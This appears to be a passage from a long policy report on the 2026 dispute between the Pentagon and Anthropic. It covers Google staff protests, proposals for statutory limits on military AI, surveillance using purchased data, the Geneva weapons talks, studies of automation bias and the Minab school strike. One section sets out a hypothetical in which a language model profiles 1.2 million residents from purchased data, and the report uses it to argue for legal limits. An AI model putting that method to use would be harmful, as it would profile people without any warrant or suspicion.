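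Congress had not seen the new contracts by July. Warren asked Hegseth to say by 20 July whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and how xAI's differed. In September, The Intercept was still relying on heavily redacted documents that it had sued to obtain.

### Protests at Google

On 27 April, the day before Google's deal became public, more than 580 of its employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on the letter. They argued that Google cannot monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, so it would have to trust the Department, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.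 The letter later had about a thousand signatures, but Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

The successful petition against Project Maven in 2018 had about 4,000 signatures. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened workers' bargaining power. She said Google had also closed many internal mailing lists, which made it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the new deal. Google could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms.

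Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop the agreement. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying Jeff Dean, who had signed the court brief supporting Anthropic, and proposing a framework that he says nobody evaluated. A Google director left in June, saying that management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) says that the BBC spoke to several tech workers, including some who had recently resigned from DeepMind.

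These protests have led to no known change in Google's contract, while OpenAI amended its own within three days. OpenAI's customers had joined the protest, and the company had published clauses that lawyers could criticise line by line. Google faced less outside pressure and published less. It also signed two months after OpenAI, when such deals were no longer new.

DeepMind's staff in Britain have since sought to unionise. On 12 November, two unions asked a government arbitration body to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The company said it had acted in good faith and respected its employees' right to choose. By 1 December, a vote covering about 1,200 London employees was expected soon, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). The campaign grew largely out of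 concern about the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza. The organisers want employees to have the right to refuse projects, such as automated killing, on ethical grounds. That would protect an engineer who declined such work, but the Pentagon could still use Gemini for any lawful purpose.

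## The case for limits set by law

Nine weeks after breaking with Anthropic, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use". Anthropic had given up a large customer, but the Department could still seek another company's model for the uses that Anthropic's two bans forbade.

A week before the break, Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that if Anthropic held firm, the government would get unconstrained AI from someone else. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, objected that a defense secretary and a chief executive were negotiating the terms without any say from the public, and that their successors could change whatever they agreed. He argued that only legislation would outlast a change of supplier or president.

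He accepted that Anthropic could refuse to sell. But he asked readers who sided with the company to imagine xAI refusing to support a president's asylum processing or civil rights enforcement in 2029. He also thought reasonable people could disagree about both red lines, since autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce casualties and automated analysis of public information might reveal real threats. His argument is about who should decide, and Congress could therefore write looser rules than Anthropic's.

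Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, traced the dispute to gaps in the law that are older than the Trump administration. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (March 2026), she wrote that contracts are no substitute for rules that keep pace with how armed forces use AI. OpenAI had negotiated its safeguards hurriedly, in private and without Congress. She also noted that neither company's agreement prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners, a long-standing worry for American allies. A contract protects only the people its parties choose to protect. An American statute might neglect foreigners too, but members of Congress would have to vote for it in public.

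Tillipman calls the present system "regulation by contract". She notes that the General Services Administration has proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies, under which an AI system could not refuse work because of its supplier's discretionary policies. As such clauses spread, limits on how the government uses AI depend more on what the law forbids.

Some members of Congress agreed that the matter was theirs to address. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) that Congress "needs to weigh in" on a tool that could lead to mass surveillance. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), Castro also wanted Congress to set the boundaries. According to a summary of the same title by his think tank, ITIF (2026), he asked the Pentagon for a doctrine on human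 control, auditing and accountability. An opinion article in DefenseScoop (2026) proposed using procurement law to make AI labs meet basic safety standards before they could win a contract. That would screen suppliers but do less to stop an officer from misusing an approved model.

### What the laws of war require of an attack

These limits would be unnecessary if both uses were already illegal, and Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, thinks they may be. His *What the Impasse Between the Defense Department and Anthropic Implies* argues that mass surveillance may violate the Fourth Amendment and that autonomous weapons may violate customary international law (the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding). If so, an "any lawful use" clause already excludes both. Dorf still thinks Anthropic had sound reasons to ask for explicit bans.

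The laws of war make several demands of anyone who plans an attack:

- *Distinction*: attackers must aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians.
- *Proportionality*: they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- *Precautions*: they must do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack if the target turns out to be wrong.
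- *Protection of people out of the fight*: they must not attack anyone who is surrendering or is too badly wounded to fight.

The quoted words come from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts these basic duties as binding.

None of these rules requires a person to choose each target. A commander could satisfy all of them by releasing a tank-hunting drone over desert where the only vehicles for miles are enemy tanks, but would probably break them by releasing it over a town full of buses and lorries. Lawyers would judge the decision by what the commander knew and could reasonably expect, so if the drone had proved accurate in tests but hit a bus anyway, there might be no violation. The rules don't specify how accurate the drone must be.

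In the Dorf on Law post *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), Dorf argues that autonomous weapons "under current conditions" would do too little to minimise civilian casualties. This is convincing for a drone choosing among people in a crowded street, but much less so for an interceptor aimed at a missile over the sea. The argument also depends on the current state of the technology, so the legal obstacle would shrink as models improved. The laws of war also do little to address Amodei's fear that a few people could command a drone army, because they regulate how armies fight, not how many people a ruler needs to obey him.

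### Who can change Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons is more specific than the laws of war, but easier to change. As Rosen points out, Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, not statute. Deputy secretaries of defense signed both the 2012 and the 2023 versions, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases. A president can order a rewrite, as Trump did in June. If the Department changes the policy, it only has to notify Congress, according to a summary of Intelligencer's *Can the Military Prevent AI From Going Full Terminator?*, an interview with a Georgetown security researcher.

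Rosen complained that updating such directives takes too long to keep up with the technology. Trump's order raises the opposite worry, that the Department could loosen the rules within months.

Even without rewriting its directive, the Department decides what the terms mean. Just Security gives an example in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter and hide before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the formation, or whether that would count as choosing a new target, which a semi-autonomous weapon may not do. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the Department's lawyers would decide. According to the article, the directive is naturally read to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons,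 but the Department has never said so directly.

### Data that agencies can buy without a warrant

The gap in surveillance law is easier to see. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. But many phone apps also collect locations and pass them, with an identifier for the phone, to advertising networks and data brokers. Brokers sell the records to marketers, investors and government agencies.

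The agencies read *Carpenter* as covering data they compel a company to hand over, but not data that anyone can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant. The National Security Agency has acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic. A 2016 manual for the Department's intelligence agencies defines "publicly available" information to include anything the public can buy. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) notes the lack of federal privacy protections, which leaves the Pentagon wide discretion under a contract that allows any legal use.

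In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required agencies to get a court order before buying such data. The Senate never voted on it.

Suppose a defence counterintelligence office has an authorised mission to find people scouting a naval base for a foreign power. It first buys a year of location records for the 2 million phones in the surrounding city. The records don't include names, but most phones are in the same place each night, so the office can identify a likely home for 1.5 million of them. It then buys property and marketing records, which let it link names to 1.2 million of the phones. A third purchase adds records of web browsing and debts.

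With human analysts, the office would have to limit itself to a few hundred people who kept returning to the base fence. A language model makes it practical to examine all 1.2 million residents, nearly all of whom have done nothing suspicious. If processing one person's file costs five cents, processing them all costs $60,000. The office gets a page on each resident, covering their church, clinic, friends, money troubles and politics, and a ranking of who seems most likely to help a foreign power.

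In the agencies' view, none of the three purchases needed a warrant, and combining records the office already holds is not a new search. Yet the result is plainly what Anthropic meant by mass surveillance of Americans. The Privacy Act of 1974 does restrict the records agencies may keep on how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, so the office might have to leave out records about churches and politics unless one of the Act's exceptions applied. A court might also extend *Carpenter* to purchases, since the justices in that case worried about how much a long record of someone's movements reveals. But until a court does, the office's lawyers can tell it to go ahead.

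Trump's June memorandum rules out "unlawful surveillance activities" and requires respect for laws protecting Americans' privacy, but it does not restrict surveillance that is already lawful. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it* (2026), an opinion article published in March, argued that only Congress could deal with tools that make it so easy to monitor people's movements, searches and associations. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has also suggested writing limits on federal law enforcement's use of such technology into law.

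### The defence bill for 2027

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, which makes it the most likely route for new rules on military AI. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its version for fiscal year 2027, *S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to Liang, its AI sections largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Coons and Reed presented their bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), as a way to adopt military AI "quickly, safely, and within the law".

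The Senate text would turn the directive's review process into law and keep its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would go further on weapon design, requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Department would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon, although it could still help with nuclear targeting.

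Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, contributed to these sections. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that his provision would keep humans in authority over lethal force. Small Wars Journal (2026) went further, saying it would block the removal of people from the kill chain and in effect override Trump's June order. The provision would stop the Department from abandoning the directive's core standard on its own. But that standard has never required a person to approve each attack, and Liang reads the text as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons, since it urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

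The supervision rule may matter more than the word "appropriate". A strict reading would exclude a drone that flies beyond radio contact and picks its own targets, because nobody could watch or stop it. That would come close to Anthropic's ban on weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely. A looser reading might require only a radio link and a stop button that work when nobody is jamming them. Congress could specify which reading applies with one sentence in a law.

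On surveillance, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the bill would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. That wording would cover the office near the naval base and protect foreign residents as well as citizens. Liang, however, found the text less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. The Department and Anthropic had trouble agreeing on what counts as mass surveillance, so a vague statutory ban could lead to the same argument in court.

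The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House bill is weaker on weapons, because it calls for updates to the Department's policies but does not strengthen human control. The House committee did look at decision-support software, which Rosen considers neglected in both law and policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that committee members wanted to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, which would go further than either of Anthropic's bans.

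Other bills deal with narrower parts of the problem. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers the Department's use of AI more generally and would ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting. In October, Gillibrand and Republican Jim Banks proposed reporting duties for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that companies would have 72 hours to tell the Department about incidents such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model.

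| Measure | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | Human judgment, supervision and testing rules in statute; limits on AI surveillance | Approved in committee in June; Senate Democrats blocked it in July |
| House defence bill | Updates to Department policy | Passed the House on 22 July |
| Coons–Reed bill | Basis of the Senate text | Largely absorbed into the Senate defence bill |
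| Schiff bill | Design and safety requirements for weapons | Sent to committee on 8 June |
| Gillibrand bill | Rules for the Department's AI, including no nuclear targeting | Sent to committee on 2 June |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Reporting duties for large AI contractors | Proposed in October |

None of these measures had become law, and the quarrel that held up the defence bill had little to do with AI. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version on 14 July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that House leaders also planned to attach a disputed voter identification law before sending the bill to the Senate. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026)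 were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

The two chambers still have to agree on one text, and they could drop the AI sections during negotiations. In late October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) was still urging lawmakers to include strong ones. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse.

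These measures mostly concern what the Department may do and what its suppliers must report. They give little guidance on whether a supplier may add its own limits, the question that started the dispute. If Congress banned the two uses for everyone, Anthropic would have less reason to insist on contract terms forbidding them, but the argument over contracts would continue if Congress passed only the reporting duties.

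### The talks in Geneva

Unlike an American statute, a treaty could also bind other countries' forces, which would partly answer the Pentagon's worry about rivals that face no limits. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is. The United Nations had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026.

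The parties to the convention decide by consensus, so a single government can block the rest. Their review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned governments in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve "meaningful human control".

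The conference did not agree to negotiate a new protocol. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reported that on 20 November the conference told its expert group to keep drafting rules until 2028. The group will also recommend whether those rules should be legally binding.

The convention's members have acted faster before. In 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas many governments expect autonomous weapons to decide future battles. Supporters of limits could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as opponents of landmines did in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

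The Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and limiting the rest. Under such a treaty, a ship could still shoot down missiles automatically, and a base could do the same to attacking drones. Emil Michael cited both cases in arguing against Anthropic's ban. The treaty would forbid drones from hunting soldiers on their own, a use that is harder to defend with his examples. It would not cover surveillance of Americans, which is a matter for American law.

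Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) connected the two disputes in March, when governments were meeting in Geneva. It called the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's red lines "a clear sign" that the Department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The rejection was weaker evidence than that, because Directive 3000.09 was still in force. Still, a government that will not promise a supplier to keep humans involved seems unlikely to make the same promise to Russia.

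### Slow laws and secret uses

Congress is slow, which is the obvious objection to relying on it. The Senate committee approved its AI sections in June, and they were still not law six months later. The committee also wanted to require a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth proposed his own Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September. Vincent reported that two months later the Department had a memo with deadlines for building it.

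Some rules don't need to change as fast as the technology. A requirement that an officer be able to stop a weapon would still make sense for next year's models, while a maximum error rate might be out of date within months. Congress could put the first kind of rule in a statute and tell the Department to set the numbers by regulation. Congress also writes a defence bill every year, which gives it a regular chance to correct its mistakes.

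Secrecy is a harder problem, because the armed services and intelligence committees can see classified material only if somebody has kept a record of it and the committees know to ask for it. The Senate's requirement to log how a weapon chose its targets would help, and so would independent testing. The bill assigns that testing to the Department's operational test office, but according to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

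Private citizens can do even less. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Someone on the list of people living near the naval base would have the same problem. A ban on buying the data would be easier to enforce than a ban on analysing it, because a purchase leaves a contract and an invoice that an inspector can find.

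Until a law passes, the Department decides what it will do with AI and each developer decides what it will sell. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* argues that a developer's only way to make the government keep its promises is to walk away. A contract is therefore a poor permanent safeguard, though a reasonable temporary one. A developer could agree in advance to end its ban on a use once Congress had legislated on it, which would weaken the complaint that a company was overruling elected officials. The Department might reply that Congress has already decided by leaving the use legal. That is hard to accept for purchased data, at least, because Congress wrote most of the relevant laws before anyone could profile a whole city cheaply.

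The Department has already accepted one such stopgap, the limit on purchased data in OpenAI's March amendment. Congress could put that limit into the defence bill, preferably without the word "intentionally", and it would then apply to every supplier's model and the Department's own software.

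## Whether human approval makes AI-assisted targeting safer

Anthropic's weapons ban, Directive 3000.09 and the Senate's defence bill all rely on people to stop AI from attacking the wrong target. With decision-support software, an officer has to notice when the software is wrong. The public evidence on how often officers do notice comes from a few experiments, some old accidents and a war whose records are mostly secret.

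### What an officer needs to catch a mistake

Suppose a program proposes an attack on a warehouse, and an officer must approve or reject it. He needs time to read the file, study the images and consider innocent explanations for what he sees. He also needs information that the program did not use. If the program classified the building as a weapons store because of an outdated database entry, an officer who checks the same entry will make the same mistake. Recent drone video or a colleague who knows the town might change his mind.

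The officer has to understand the software as well as the target. He may know what a weapons store looks like but not that the program often mistakes fuel lorries for missile launchers. He must also be able to reject a target without suffering for it. If he can approve a target with one click but must justify each rejection in writing, he will probably approve some that he doubts.

Extra time cannot make up for a lack of independent information. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and a careful officer catches nine errors out of ten. He will approve five wrong targets. But if 30 of the 50 errors come from a database that the officer also relies on, he will catch none of those, however long he takes. If he still catches 18 of the other 20, he will approve 32 wrong targets.

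### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, for both.

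The participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they played ten real ones. In each, they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training. They randomly varied whether the advice was right.

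People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, though, because some of the advice was right. The researchers also compared different people, not the same people before and after training, so they could not show that a short course on AI would make an officer trust AI too much.

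In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier study. They focused on the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%.

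Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. The researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets did much better, but they still followed some wrong suggestions despite having the evidence in front of them.

Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the civilians barely reacted to the description. It is sensible to give more weight to advice from a tested system, but if the Department certified a poor system as reliable, officers who thought like these cadets would trust it more.

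The cadets were counted as not following correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds, and the civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answers. The totals behind the percentages roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so many of the apparent rejections may have come from people whose first answer was already right.

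The cadets were students earning a small course bonus, and nobody would die if they answered wrong. They also did not use a real AI model. The adviser only gave its verdict on an aircraft, whereas a language model can give an officer a page of fluent reasons. Its errors also tend to look plausible. As Kahn and colleagues point out, the design could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An officer reviewing a target list makes this kind of error by approving a target because the software failed to mention a school.

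More accurate software may lead officers to catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 999 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to check the next one closely. The total number of wrong attacks might still fall, because the software would make fewer mistakes.

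### Failures in air defence

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Patriot's software tracks objects and is designed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in those functions helped cause both accidents, and the crews' usual practice of leaving the system on its automated settings made the failures worse. This practice gave the crews little chance to correct the system's errors, even though they were there to supervise it.

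Emil Michael's best examples in favour of autonomy were also defences against missiles. The Patriot cases do not refute his argument, because a crew could not stop a ballistic missile without software. But they show that a defensive weapon can kill friendly troops when other aircraft are in the same airspace. That danger hardly arises for an interceptor in orbit.

An earlier disaster resulted instead from human error. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification in favor of their own mistaken judgment.

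### The pace of the Iran war

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Department's public demonstrations, in which a user picks a target that the software has detected, compares the available ways of striking it by time, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials as saying that US forces relied on Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

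Accounts of what Claude did within this system differ. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". But The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference may be small in practice, since an officer who sees 40 points of interest on a map will probably look for targets there first. Maven also used Grok for operations against Iran, according to a government court brief cited in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

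US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If, for illustration, 20 teams had shared the work without stopping, each could have spent about 29 minutes on a target. The military would have needed about 83 teams working around the clock to spend two hours on each target.

The pace then slowed. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about one target every four minutes, so if the same 20 teams shared the work, each would have 84 minutes to review a target.

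These averages may make the reviews look more hurried than they were, because planners could have studied many of the first day's targets long before the war. But a building approved as a target months earlier may have changed since, so someone still has to check it before the attack.

The military adopted Maven to do this work faster and with fewer people. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, doubts that any of the time saved went into checking targets. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time officers had to review targets was "exceedingly small" and that commanders had confused speed and scale with victory. In July, according to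 Axios sources quoted in the same article, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Early figures from Iranian state media were higher.

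In March, a US official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that the military had opened a formal investigation (Michigan Public, 2026). In late June, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us," and added that he had not read the Pentagon's report, according to an Associated Press reconstruction (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The first explanations concerned the target list. One person told the Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot was in the same area but did not know whether officials had confused the two. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried the Post's report on 11 March.

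In September, officials familiar with the inquiry gave Bloomberg a fuller account of its findings. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises them. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed a playground, sports markings, and walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound. Some analysts had noticed these changes, but nobody entered them in the military's main targeting database. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder, investigators found that one analyst's note had been missed and that computer systems did not exchange data.

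Some people in the chain of command may have known that the files were unreliable. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the target-development platform itself contained alerts. If their account is accurate, people overruled the software's warnings.

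The military also had fewer people whose job was to prevent such mistakes. NPR reported that Hegseth had dramatically cut back the Pentagon office Congress had created for that purpose. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the causes listed in the unreleased review included reduced staffing, outdated intelligence and reliance on Maven.

People disagree about how much AI is to blame for the Minab strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said that humans had caused the error. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan: a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of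 them children. Both happened before the military had language models to help with targeting.

Bloomberg, however, reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's investigation had found that AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. Even so, the software may have been working as its makers intended when it recommended a building listed as a military facility. The fault would then lie in the database and in the decision to act on it without a fresh check. A buyer could still fairly complain that the software let an old entry pass as a current target.

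It is even less clear whether Claude contributed. The heise online article *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That seems likely given how Maven works, but his statement is not a published finding.

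The official inquiry has moved slowly. The Pentagon gave it to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, according to lawmakers cited in a CNN report carried by KEYT. On 19 May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November. Until it does, outsiders cannot check who approved the target, how long they looked at it or which images they saw.

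If the reported findings are right, more time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at recent images. The American government already had the information that would have saved the children, but the people choosing targets did not have it in their main database or did not stop to look for it. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors if it just copies what the military already does.

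### Whether the red lines were too narrow

In June, Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei about the strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said the use did not break the company's rules, because "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reported the interview. *Amodei smiles awkwardly, says Claude use in strike that killed 120 girls* (Paul, 2026) also quotes him as saying that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines".

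Amodei was right about the scope of the ban. But he said he also thought the military had followed the principle that humans make the decisions. As The Next Web objected, he could not know that without knowing how the military had used the model.

This gives critics of Anthropic a strong argument. The company risked its government business to prevent a use of AI that the Pentagon said it was not seeking, while allowing one that was already helping US forces strike hundreds of targets a day. If officers approve targets too quickly to find mistakes, their approval does little to protect the people in the targeted buildings, and it may do harm by reassuring commanders and the public that someone has checked. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that human decisions could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who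 had called Anthropic's red lines reasonable, asked, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" He feared that adding Claude to Maven could dilute human judgment.

A Ukrainian drone developer made a similar point in March, telling Military Times that Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

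Some critics overstate Maven's autonomy. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asks why the military used Claude to attack Iran with "lethal autonomous weapons", and cites Claude's role in Maven as the example. Maven is a decision-support system, and calling it an autonomous weapon hides the actual problem, which is that an attack can kill a school full of children even when a person is in charge of every attack.

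Even hurried approval may serve the ban's other purpose, which was to stop a few people from seizing power with obedient drones, though it does much less to protect foreign civilians. An officer with 86 seconds to decide cannot tell whether a warehouse in Iran holds missiles or furniture, but he can recognize a request to bomb an American city and refuse it.

Anthropic could have tried to write a wider rule into its contract, such as requiring a recent image of every target or a second, independent source. Such a rule would have addressed the reported causes of the Minab strike more directly than a ban on autonomy did. But Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts or satellite images, so it could not have known whether officers were following it. The Department already complained that the company wanted a veto over operations, and a condition on each target would have made that complaint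 far more plausible. The Department could impose such a rule on itself, or Congress could require it by law.

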